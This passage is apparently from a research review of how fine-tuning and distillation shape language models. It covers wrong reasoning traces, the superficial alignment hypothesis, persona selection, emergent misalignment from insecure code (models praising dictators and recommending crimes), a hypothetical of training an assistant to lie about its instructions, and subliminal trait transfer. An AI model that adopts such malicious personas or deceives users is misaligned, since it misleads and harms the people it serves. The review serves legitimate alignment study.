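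One explanation is that each unknown example trains the model to produce an answer it has no basis for, and the model then does the same on other questions. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it measured wrong answers and not tone. Later research also supports it. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) summarise studies from 2025 as showing that SFT changes how confident a model's responses are, not where it stores facts. They cite other studies as finding that forcing new knowledge into a model during SFT makes hallucination worse.

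Copying confidence is different from copying a useless step. When the speaker knows the answer, sounding sure helps the listener judge how far to rely on it.

### Reasoning traces that reach wrong answers

In a common form of distillation, developers train a smaller student model on the reasoning traces of a stronger teacher model. They usually discard traces that end in a wrong answer. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested whether discarding them matters. They had a teacher model attempt 3,000 maths problems 16 times each, which gave 22,222 traces with right answers and 25,778 with wrong ones. They trained separate copies of four student models on each set.

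On five maths benchmarks, students trained only on wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones. Since the students could already solve some problems before this training, it is fairer to compare their improvement, and those trained on wrong answers improved 94.7% as much. The results varied between models. With the standard loss, a small Qwen model rose from 6.9% to 26.5% with right traces and to 25.9% with wrong ones. A Llama model rose from 17.5% to 29.2% with right traces and to 26.7% with wrong ones, which is only about 79% of the gain.

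Yu and colleagues explain this with a "behavioral hypothesis", which holds that distilling long traces helps mainly by teaching the student to work step by step with knowledge it already has. As a control, they selected problems that two larger Qwen models could already solve in at least seven of eight attempts, and trained the models only on correct traces for those problems. The models improved about as much on the benchmarks as after training on a random set of 3,000 problems. Learning new answers to particular problems can't explain much of that improvement, though the traces could still have taught general methods.

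Another of their measurements supports the hypothesis. Before training, the small Qwen model solved 50.5% of the benchmark problems at least once in 16 attempts, but only 6.9% of its individual attempts were right. After training on wrong traces, it solved 56.1% of the problems at least once, and 25.9% of its attempts were right. Training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Like Bandura's children before they were offered juice, the model had learned more than its performance showed.

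But a trace with a wrong answer can contain a lot of good reasoning. Yu and colleagues give the example of a long product of fractions in which nearly everything cancels. The correct trace starts at 2/1 and gets 502. The wrong one starts one term too late, at 3/2, cancels the terms properly and gets 503/2. They acknowledge that many of their wrong traces were nearly correct in this way. A student that copies such a trace copies a sound method along with a mistake, so the experiment doesn't show that students can learn equally well from nonsense.

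### RL after corrupted demonstrations

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that wrong traces did much more damage. They used a script to insert errors, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into correct solutions to school maths problems. The script usually carried the error through to the end of the solution. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on 361 versions of the data and counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. After SFT alone, accuracy fell from 43.61% with clean data to an average of 13.80% when every example contained an error.

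School maths solutions have only a few steps, so one altered equation can spoil most of the trace. The errors were also more regular than a capable teacher's slips, which may have made them easier to learn. These differences could explain why Misra and colleagues saw a large drop and Yu and colleagues didn't. Accuracy suffered most when correct reasoning was paired with a wrong answer, and least when wrong reasoning was paired with a correct answer.

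Misra and colleagues then trained all the models with RL on the original problems, rewarding correct answers. A model's accuracy after SFT was almost no use for predicting its accuracy after RL. Accuracy returned to about 60% whatever the SFT data had been, and the model with the worst starting point finished only 1.83 percentage points below the one that had begun with clean traces.

SFT was still useful, since RL without it reached only 35.00%. But eight examples of nonsense arithmetic, one of which gives 26 as the sum of 655 and 115, were enough preparation for the model to reach 69.30% after RL. It reached 60.71% after SFT on thousands of correct solutions. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learned the form from SFT and the reasoning from RL. They suggest that extensive SFT on full solutions had limited the range of methods the model tried during RL.

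The layout of those eight examples played no part in the mathematics, but it mattered for scoring. The script that marked the final tests accepted an answer only if it came at the end, after a row of four hash signs, so a correct number written elsewhere would have scored nothing. Copying the layout was therefore sensible even when everything else in the example was wrong. The study covers one small model and one set of problems, and a larger model might need less help with layout.

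### The closest case to overimitation

To test whether a model copies useless steps, researchers need demonstrations that contain such a step but still reach the right result. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, made such demonstrations for questions about short texts. In one example, the text lists a man's employers with dates, and the question asks where else he worked while he was at a certain university. A correct trace identifies the type of question and then quotes the fact that answers it. For the wrong traces, the researchers used the wrong type and an irrelevant fact but kept the correct answer. They also trained models on answers with no trace. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

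| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Simple stories | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Simple stories | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

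No kind of trace was best on every task. Wrong traces did some harm on the web searches, and a larger Llama model also did slightly worse with them on the questions about dates. On the simple stories, the Qwen model trained on wrong traces never quoted the right facts before answering, yet 95.2% of its answers were right. It did slightly better with no trace at all. The model was writing out a step that contributed nothing to its answer, much as a child copies an unnecessary tap on the lid before opening the box.

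The other cases resemble overimitation less. A policy that brakes for the light and a model that complies because a request asks for a list have both learned to respond to the wrong cue. Their mistakes are a little like the child's in the causal explanation of overimitation, where the child wrongly thinks the tap opens the box. But the child only adds a harmless step to an action that still works, whereas the policy's mistake ruins the action. Learning a layout that the marking script requires isn't overimitation either, because the layout affects the result.

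Even copying the useless traces resembles overimitation only in outward behaviour. Many of the children were free to take the shorter route, and some had been told to avoid silly extra steps. The Qwen model, however, was trained directly to write every word of the useless step, so its copying gives no reason to think it had accepted a rule or misunderstood the task.

A better comparison would look at what happens once the pressure to copy stops. RL that rewards only correct answers is one such test, because the model is free to drop the useless step. This kind of RL corrected the harmful errors in Misra and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't penalize a step that doesn't reduce accuracy, so there is little to remove it. Bhambri and colleagues mention a companion study in which models trained from scratch to solve mazes did about as well with traces swapped in from other mazes. The loose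 connection between valid traces and right answers persisted after RL. Researchers could also adapt the puppet test by asking a trained model to grade correct answers that omit the useless step. If the model marked them down even when told to grade only for correctness, it would be applying the step as a standard to others, as the children did when they protested.

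## Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Misra and colleagues' small model seems to have learned mainly the form of an answer from SFT, and the superficial alignment hypothesis is a similar claim about assistants in general. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training, which they call alignment, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model could continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a reply from a helpful expert, and on this view fine-tuning teaches it to choose the reply. If so, a small set of examples should be enough.

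### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples and used no RL. They took 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow and 150 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing. They wrote another 200 examples themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. They wanted varied prompts but a consistent response style, so they left out first-person Stack Exchange answers and began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question.

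Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a smaller model, training on better responses and more varied prompts helped, while adding more examples of the same kind did little.

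These percentages include ties, and the workers still preferred GPT-4 more often than not. But the experiment showed that a thousand good examples can turn a base model into an assistant people like. It is weaker evidence about knowledge, because the workers chose the response they preferred without checking answers against a key. They could have preferred a wrong response because it was clear and polite.

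### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing base models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. The fine-tuned model first wrote a response, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same prompt and the response so far, then checked where it ranked the fine-tuned model's choice. They called the position unshifted if that token ranked first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

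They tried this on 1,000 prompts with Llama 2 and its chat version, which had been through SFT and RL. The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Results were similar for two pairs in which the second model had been through SFT alone. In a response about dogs, the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about the breed's size were mostly at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were often words such as "Thank", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues also found that some base models could match or beat their fine-tuned versions when given only some instructions and three well-written examples in the prompt.

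The measure favors the base model, because the fine-tuned model has written everything before the token being compared. Once a response begins "Thank you for asking! The", the base model can often finish it well, but it might never have begun that way.

The measure also counts every position equally. Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog. The base model would begin with "Sure", while the fine-tuned model begins a 40-token refusal with "Sorry". If the base model ranks each of the other 39 tokens first once it has seen "Sorry", only 2.5% of positions have shifted, even though the user gets a refusal instead of a method. Lin and colleagues count "sorry" and "cannot" as stylistic tokens, but a word that determines whether the model helps is not only a matter of style.

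*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, tested how much a few tokens can matter, though in RL on mathematics, not SFT. RL left the token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one model and more than 98% in another. The team then had the base model write solutions but replaced a small fraction of its tokens with the RL-trained model's choices. As they replaced more, accuracy rose towards the RL-trained model's. When they put a similarly small number of the base model's choices into the RL-trained model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the base model's level.

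SFT usually changes more positions than RL. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' measure to models trained on reasoning tasks and found that SFT left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%, while RL produced smaller changes. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found that RL on mathematics mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", while SFT also shifted many words unrelated to the task.

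Reasoning models fit the hypothesis less well than ordinary assistants. Lin and colleagues found that a base model agrees more with its fine-tuned version as a response goes on, presumably because the text so far makes the expected style clear. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a large model trained on the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 with small models without that training. The rate of disagreement was about 20% of positions early in the response, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. A small model with reasoning training agreed with the large one throughout, so size probably wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

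Most of the disagreements came at the start of sentences, on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". A word like "wait" can affect more than style, because it can begin a check that catches a mistake. When Li and colleagues had the large model write the first few tokens of sentences and a weaker model finish them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four sets of difficult problems.

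Measurements inside the model also suggest that SFT leaves much of it largely unchanged. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and Zhao and colleagues found that SFT changes the last layers most and the middle ones little. But when they trained only some of the layers on school mathematics, the middle ones gave better results than those at either end. The layers that change most in ordinary SFT are therefore not necessarily the best ones to train for a new skill.

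### Copying ChatGPT's style without its facts

In 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open models on its outputs. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tried this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using conversations that people had shared online. The approach seemed to work at first, as crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

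The model had learned ChatGPT's style. Before the training, it wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. Afterwards it did so in 81%, almost the same as the 83% for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia.

| Fine-tuning data | 7-billion-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
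|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| General conversations with ChatGPT | 10% | 15% |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22% | 27% |

ChatGPT scored 31%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning adds little knowledge, and that developers would gain more from better base models. They also showed that crowd workers can prefer a confident style and miss the errors, which weakens the evidence from LIMA.

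In the last row of the table, about 6,000 examples of a single task brought the larger model most of the way to ChatGPT's score on it. So the "false promise" in the paper's title applies to copying ChatGPT in general, not to copying it at one task. The scores alone can't show whether the examples taught the model new facts or helped it produce facts it already had.

### Distillation of reasoning

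Developers have since had much more success with distillation, mainly because students now train on the teacher's reasoning traces as well as its answers. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reviews this research and describes the method as highly effective for teaching complex problem-solving, with the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the leading example. Even traces with wrong answers can help, as Yu and colleagues found, but the teacher's ability still limits the student's.

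More capable students don't necessarily refute the hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on just 1,000 samples brought a model level with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. According to the paper, the model could already reason and learned only to write its reasoning out. The paper also claims that no later training can bring out an ability that pretraining never supplied.

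That last claim goes further than the evidence. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates making an existing behaviour more likely from adding one the model could not have reached. It argues that SFT can do either, because very good demonstrations may teach behaviour the model would not have produced by itself. One way to tell the two apart is to sample the model many times before training. If it solves a problem once in 16 attempts, training may only need to make that success more common. If it fails 10,000 times and then succeeds after training on demonstrations of related problems, it has probably gained a new behaviour.

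Deng and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 difficult problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1, and it did worse on competition mathematics than before. They think small models tend to overfit long and complex demonstrations. The effects of fine-tuning can also be confined to one kind of task. In *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026), student models trained on five different sets of 5,000 examples scored between 4% and 68% on one coding test, but their scores on each general-knowledge test stayed within about two points of each other.

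Distillation has also become a dispute between governments. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model from Alibaba. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

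The documents show that Chinese developers use outputs from American models, but not how much of their progress comes from doing so. Measuring that would require training the same base model with and without those outputs. According to the story, distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, but it can preserve selected skills in a smaller one. Gudibande and colleagues found something similar when they trained on one kind of question.

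### Reasoning improves after style has stopped

If fine-tuning taught only style, it should stop helping once a model had learned the style. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested this by fine-tuning base models on sets of 100 to 10,000 examples and sorting their mistakes by type. For mathematics and multi-step questions, most of the improvement in formatting came from the first 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples.

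Accuracy followed a power law, rising in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. If b were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, taking a model from 20% to about 36%. The pattern has to break down eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but accuracy kept rising after the first few hundred examples, where the hypothesis would suggest it levels off.

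Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of a Llama model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. They tested both models on new problems and used GPT-4o to choose between their responses.

| Training examples | Correct answers | Responses GPT-4o preferred |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's 1,000 | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| 1,000 mathematics problems | 46.5% | 0.24% |

The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This is a strong objection to LIMA's method, since preference was its main measure of success. On the multi-step questions, however, the judge favoured the more accurate model, so preferences are not always this misleading.

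A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the extra examples made the model better at using an ability it already had, as seems to have happened with Yu and colleagues' small Qwen model. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for this possibility themselves. But the disagreement is then partly about the word "capability", because it's unclear from the hypothesis as Zhou and colleagues stated it whether a model that solves a problem once in 16 attempts has the capability.

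### Counting the information that fine-tuning adds

In February 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposed a definition that avoids the words "knowledge" and "capability". It defines a task's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a chosen level of performance. The researchers ask how short that program can be if it may use a pretrained model whose size isn't counted. Their version of the hypothesis is that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model but only a short one with it.

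Suppose a program must name the capitals of 200 countries. Without a model, it needs a table of about 4,000 bytes, at 20 bytes for each country and its capital. If a pretrained model gets 180 capitals right when given a 50-byte prompt, a program that uses the model needs only the prompt to score 90%. To score 100%, it must also list the 20 corrections, which take about 400 bytes.

| Target | Without the model | With the model |
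|---|---|---|
| 90% correct | 3,600 bytes | 50 bytes |
| 100% correct | 4,000 bytes | 450 bytes |

In this example, the pretrained model saves 3,550 bytes at either level, but the second program must be nine times as long to reach 100% as to reach 90%. The paper's answer to Raghavendra and colleagues is that performance can keep improving with more examples even if the hypothesis is true, because a small amount of information may be enough for good performance while the last few points require much more.

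For real tasks, the researchers tried three kinds of program. The shortest gave the model a prompt, the next fine-tuned it on a compressed set of examples, and the longest stored changes to its parameters. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model reached 72.2% on school mathematics problems with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. Without a program, none of the three models they tested scored above 29.6%. A program of about 150 kilobytes brought the Olmo model to 78.4%. The smaller Olmo 3 model improved substantially at translating English into French with a program of only about 500 bytes.

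The team also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the smaller Olmo model needed a program of roughly 600 kilobytes to reach its best score in mathematics. Afterwards, lengthening the program beyond about one kilobyte made little difference. On this account, pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach. Part of the effect may come from the post-training data, which included the training examples for that mathematics test.

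Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the measured lengths are upper limits. The definition also sets no threshold for how short a program must be before the learning counts as superficial. It replaces the question of whether fine-tuning is superficial with the question of how much information a given result requires. This makes the hypothesis easier to test, but it no longer implies that fine-tuning adds only style, since a 545-byte program could contain an instruction to lie whenever the user mentions money as well as a greeting and a preferred layout.

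### A small change can select a different character

None of these experiments was designed to test what a model values. The hypothesis concerns knowledge and abilities, and a model that knows how a poison works may or may not be willing to explain it. Zhou and colleagues included 13 training examples in which the assistant partly or fully rejected a harmful request and gave its reasons. LIMA then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. They reported no comparison with a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unknown how much those examples contributed.

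If pretraining has already given a model many dispositions, such as those of the honest, careless and cruel people whose writing it has learned to predict, fine-tuning only has to select among them. Selection takes very little information, since ten yes-or-no choices are enough to pick one character out of 1,024 (2¹⁰). The hypothesis could therefore be right about how little fine-tuning adds, even if fine-tuning determines whether the assistant is honest or deceptive. This argument assumes that pretraining has made whole characters available to select, which is the idea behind the personas of Marks and colleagues.

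A small change in a model's responses can also hide a larger change in how it will react to more training. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models towards some behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, and then weakened that behaviour by training them on other data. When they repeated the original training, the models regained the behaviour faster than they had first learned it, so the first round had left an effect that their responses no longer showed. Counting shifted tokens would miss such an effect, so it can't replace testing whether a disposition survives further training.

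## Can copied conduct carry the values behind it?

A demonstration can pass on a value if it is evidence about the demonstrator's character and the learner's character changes to match. Marks and colleagues think fine-tuning works roughly like this. In their persona selection model, a model learns personas in pretraining, and later training selects and refines one of them, called the Assistant. To predict what a demonstration will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt. Training on the response should make the Assistant more like that character, even in conversations about other subjects.

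Suppose developers want an assistant to keep its instructions private. They could train it to say that it doesn't know them, or that it can't disclose them. Both responses keep the instructions private, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training on the first response would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general.

### Working out who would say this

The idea can be written as Bayes' rule. Let c be a character, x the prompt and y the demonstrated response. If the prompt alone says nothing about the character, then

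P(c | x, y) = P(c) · P(y | x, c) / Σ P(c′) · P(y | x, c′)

where the sum runs over all the characters. Suppose there are only three, and the demonstration is a piece of insecure code that the user did not ask for. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing the code | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
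| Careless | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.67 |
| Malicious | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.030 | 0.27 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.112 | 1.00 |

Carelessness is still the best explanation, but the malicious character is now more than five times as likely as before. A malicious character would also give bad answers about medicine or money, so one lesson about code makes those answers more likely too.

Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach students how to spot it. If all three characters would comply, the second column of numbers is 1 in every row, and the probabilities stay at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The model has practised writing the same code, but the code is no longer evidence about which character wrote it.

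The rule predicts the direction of a change better than its size. Each unrequested example doubles the odds of malicious against careless, which start at 1 to 5. After ten examples the odds are about 205 to 1, so thousands of examples should leave almost no probability on careless. Fine-tuned models don't change that completely. Marks and colleagues themselves consider it somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning simply updates a model's probabilities in this way.

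### Bad code and bad character

In a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in response to questions unrelated to code. They gave such answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was most pronounced in GPT-4o and a Qwen coding model, and did not arise from training on secure code.

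Betley and colleagues also trained models on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course. Most of the broad misconduct disappeared, as the Bayesian example predicts. The models were trained to copy nearly identical tokens in both cases, so copying the code cannot by itself explain the difference.

Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches bullying, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting.

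Developers can use the effect deliberately, by adding a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts so that the behaviour doesn't spread. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a different explanation for why this works, which is that the model may learn the behaviour but show it only when something in the context triggers it. To test this, researchers would have to put the request, or something like it, into unrelated prompts.

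Nadaf's attempt to reproduce the comparison failed on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the educational version, the reverse of the expected result. A finer measurement did show the expected difference. In 69% of the groups of test questions, the first training step on insecure code did more to favour misaligned answers over aligned ones than the same step on the educational version. But the difference was small, about 7% of the effect the two versions had in common. How a request changes what a model learns may therefore depend a good deal on the model.

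### Signs of a character inside the model

If fine-tuning selects a character, researchers should be able to find some trace of that character in the model's internal activity. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports one in GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features. Artificially activating one of these features pushed the original model towards misalignment more than activating any other did. They named it the "toxic persona" feature after finding that the pretraining documents that activated it in the base model contained quotes from morally questionable characters. The feature existed before anyone trained the model to misbehave, which is good evidence for selection.

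Nadaf looked for a character more directly. He gave the Qwen model the same response twice, once describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as cautious. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity came from the description of the speaker. The difference was similar across four unrelated subjects. When Nadaf removed this component of the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad advice, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size changed nothing. Adding the component to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

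However, removing the component also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a bad habit while its character stays the same. Nadaf also started with a model that had already had assistant training, so the component may not have come from pretraining.

Bad behaviour might also spread without anything like an inference about character, because updates that help with the training task may happen to change parameters that matter for other tasks. Nadaf tested this by dividing a fixed amount of bad advice among four subjects. Someone who gives bad advice about everything is more likely to be malicious than someone who gives it only about sport, so if the persona account is right, the divided data should make bad behaviour spread more. The divided data did produce more broad misalignment, and the increase was larger than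 merging four separately trained models could explain.

It also seems to matter whether the bad behaviour is the Assistant's. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning models on human-written documents related to misaligned personas did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the same content did. Cruel text is evidence about whoever is speaking, and the Assistant is the speaker only in the question-and-answer data. But the questions and answers were synthetic, so the format may not be the only difference that mattered.

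### How far bad behaviour spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on unsafe answers about one subject, such as medicine, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers about others, such as DIY. Models that had learned the medical behaviour more thoroughly also gave more unsafe DIY advice. When they converted each percentage into a distance along a bell curve, the results for all five models lay close to one straight line. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual safeguards against overfitting mostly moved a model along that line, so reducing the spread to other subjects in this way also reduced how well the model learned the medical behaviour.

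Training only part of the model changed the slope from medicine to DIY, which was 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained and 0.37 when only the last three were. Suppose the rate of unsafe medical answers rises from 50% to 84%, which is one unit on the converted scale, and the DIY rate starts at 16%. The DIY rate would then rise to about 36% with a slope of 0.63 and about 26% with a slope of 0.37.

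The persona account doesn't explain this, because the demonstrations are evidence for the same character whichever layers the developer trains. How much of a character a model takes on must depend partly on the mechanics of training. The result doesn't hold for every trait, since excessive flattery spread to new subjects almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained.

### What ordinary SFT does to a model's views

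Many SFT datasets were not meant to teach values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether such datasets do so anyway. They fine-tuned four base models on two popular datasets: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains AI-written tasks and answers. During training, they repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

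The models' answers shifted early in training toward the stance most common in the data. In a small Llama model trained on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points within the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point, while that of a supportive answer rose by 15. The researchers classified 72.3% of WildChat's relevant examples as neutral and 67% of Alpaca's as supportive.

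They then applied preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two responses over the other. With two standard datasets, this mostly left the models' views as they were after SFT. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets usually differ in length, tone or style but take much the same position, so they contain little information about values. However, one of the three methods made answers about climate change 27 points more supportive.

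The researchers had an AI model write opposing answers to 9,453 prompts to test what happens when the two responses disagree. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a separate scoring model, then increased a model's support for immigration by 53 points when supportive answers were preferred. A standard form of RL hardly changed the same model's views, probably because it penalises large departures from the model that SFT produced. The views that SFT sets therefore persist partly because later training rarely challenges them.

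It is less clear whether these views are values. A model gives up nothing by saying that it supports immigration, and a neutral answer may just be a polite way to avoid the subject. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's side and often declined to take a position. A model that copies this has learned to be noncommittal, which is different from caring about fairness to both sides. The test questions were also on topics that the training data covered, so the answers are weak evidence of how a model would act in unfamiliar situations.

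### Training on one value at a time

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to the definition of a value, because acting on one value meant giving up another. In one scenario, a user with no time to consult anyone wants a plain yes or no about whether to prune their roses before a frost. The model can give a yes or no, or admit that the answer depends on local conditions.

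The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For each value, they generated 5,000 demonstrations with an AI model instructed to put that value above everything else, and fine-tuned four base models on them separately. They also trained models on 49 of the values with DPO. They tested every model on scenarios drawn from a set of 11,188.

Their score measures how much of the possible improvement a model achieved. If a model follows a value in 60% of conflicts before training and 70% afterwards, it has gained 10 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 0.25. If it falls to 45%, it has lost 15 of its 60 points, for a score of −0.25. On average, training on a value raised its score by between 0.26 and 0.42, depending on the model and the method. SFT can therefore teach a preference that the model applies in new situations, even when it conflicts with other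 aims, though most of the possible improvement remains. The demonstrator had only been told to hold the value, as in the experiment by Khursheed and colleagues.

Training on one value also changed others. In one Qwen model trained with DPO, the average effect was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18, in either direction, on the rest. One value fell by 0.79. The side effects were similar across models, especially those trained with the same method, so they aren't just noise.

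These side effects were hard to predict from the values' descriptions. The similarity of two descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one value affected the other. The correlation was 0.45 for a measure that compared the model's internal activity when a response followed a value with its activity when a response went against it. This fits the idea that a model acquires clusters of traits, like those of a character, rather than separate rules. But a correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so a developer who used the measure to choose demonstrations would still often get unexpected side effects.

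Liu and colleagues also trained a model on each of 64 different sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated one of the values into the conversation and asked the model to continue. Models trained on values with similar internal activity were more likely to return to them (correlation 0.43). A model may be harder to talk out of values that form a coherent character than out of a list of unrelated ones.

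### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In all these experiments, a reader could see the trait in the demonstrations. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also pick up a trait from data in which nobody can see it, and they called this subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student model on the sequences, and the student becomes more likely to favour cats when asked about animals.

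In one version of the experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the researchers filtered out visible references to the trait, trained each student on 10,000 samples and tested it with 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" The training data consists of sequences like "845, 778, 982", according to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), but a student may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" That paper's title attributes the effect to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters, so the effect may be less general than the first results suggested.

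The effect appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same base model. This may matter because of how the two models' parameters relate. Suppose the model normally continues a certain list with a 7 in 10% of cases, and the instruction to love cats changes this to 10.3%. A reader learns nothing about cats from the extra sevens, but the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, so the change that makes 7 slightly more likely may overlap with the change that the instruction caused in the teacher. Repeated over thousands of lists, this could make the student fond of cats too. In a model with different parameters, the extra sevens would be connected with something else.

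Later research supports this kind of explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises a finding that the instruction given to the teacher has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed pattern to the teacher's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar pattern. Another group found that the transfer depends on the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removed the transfer.

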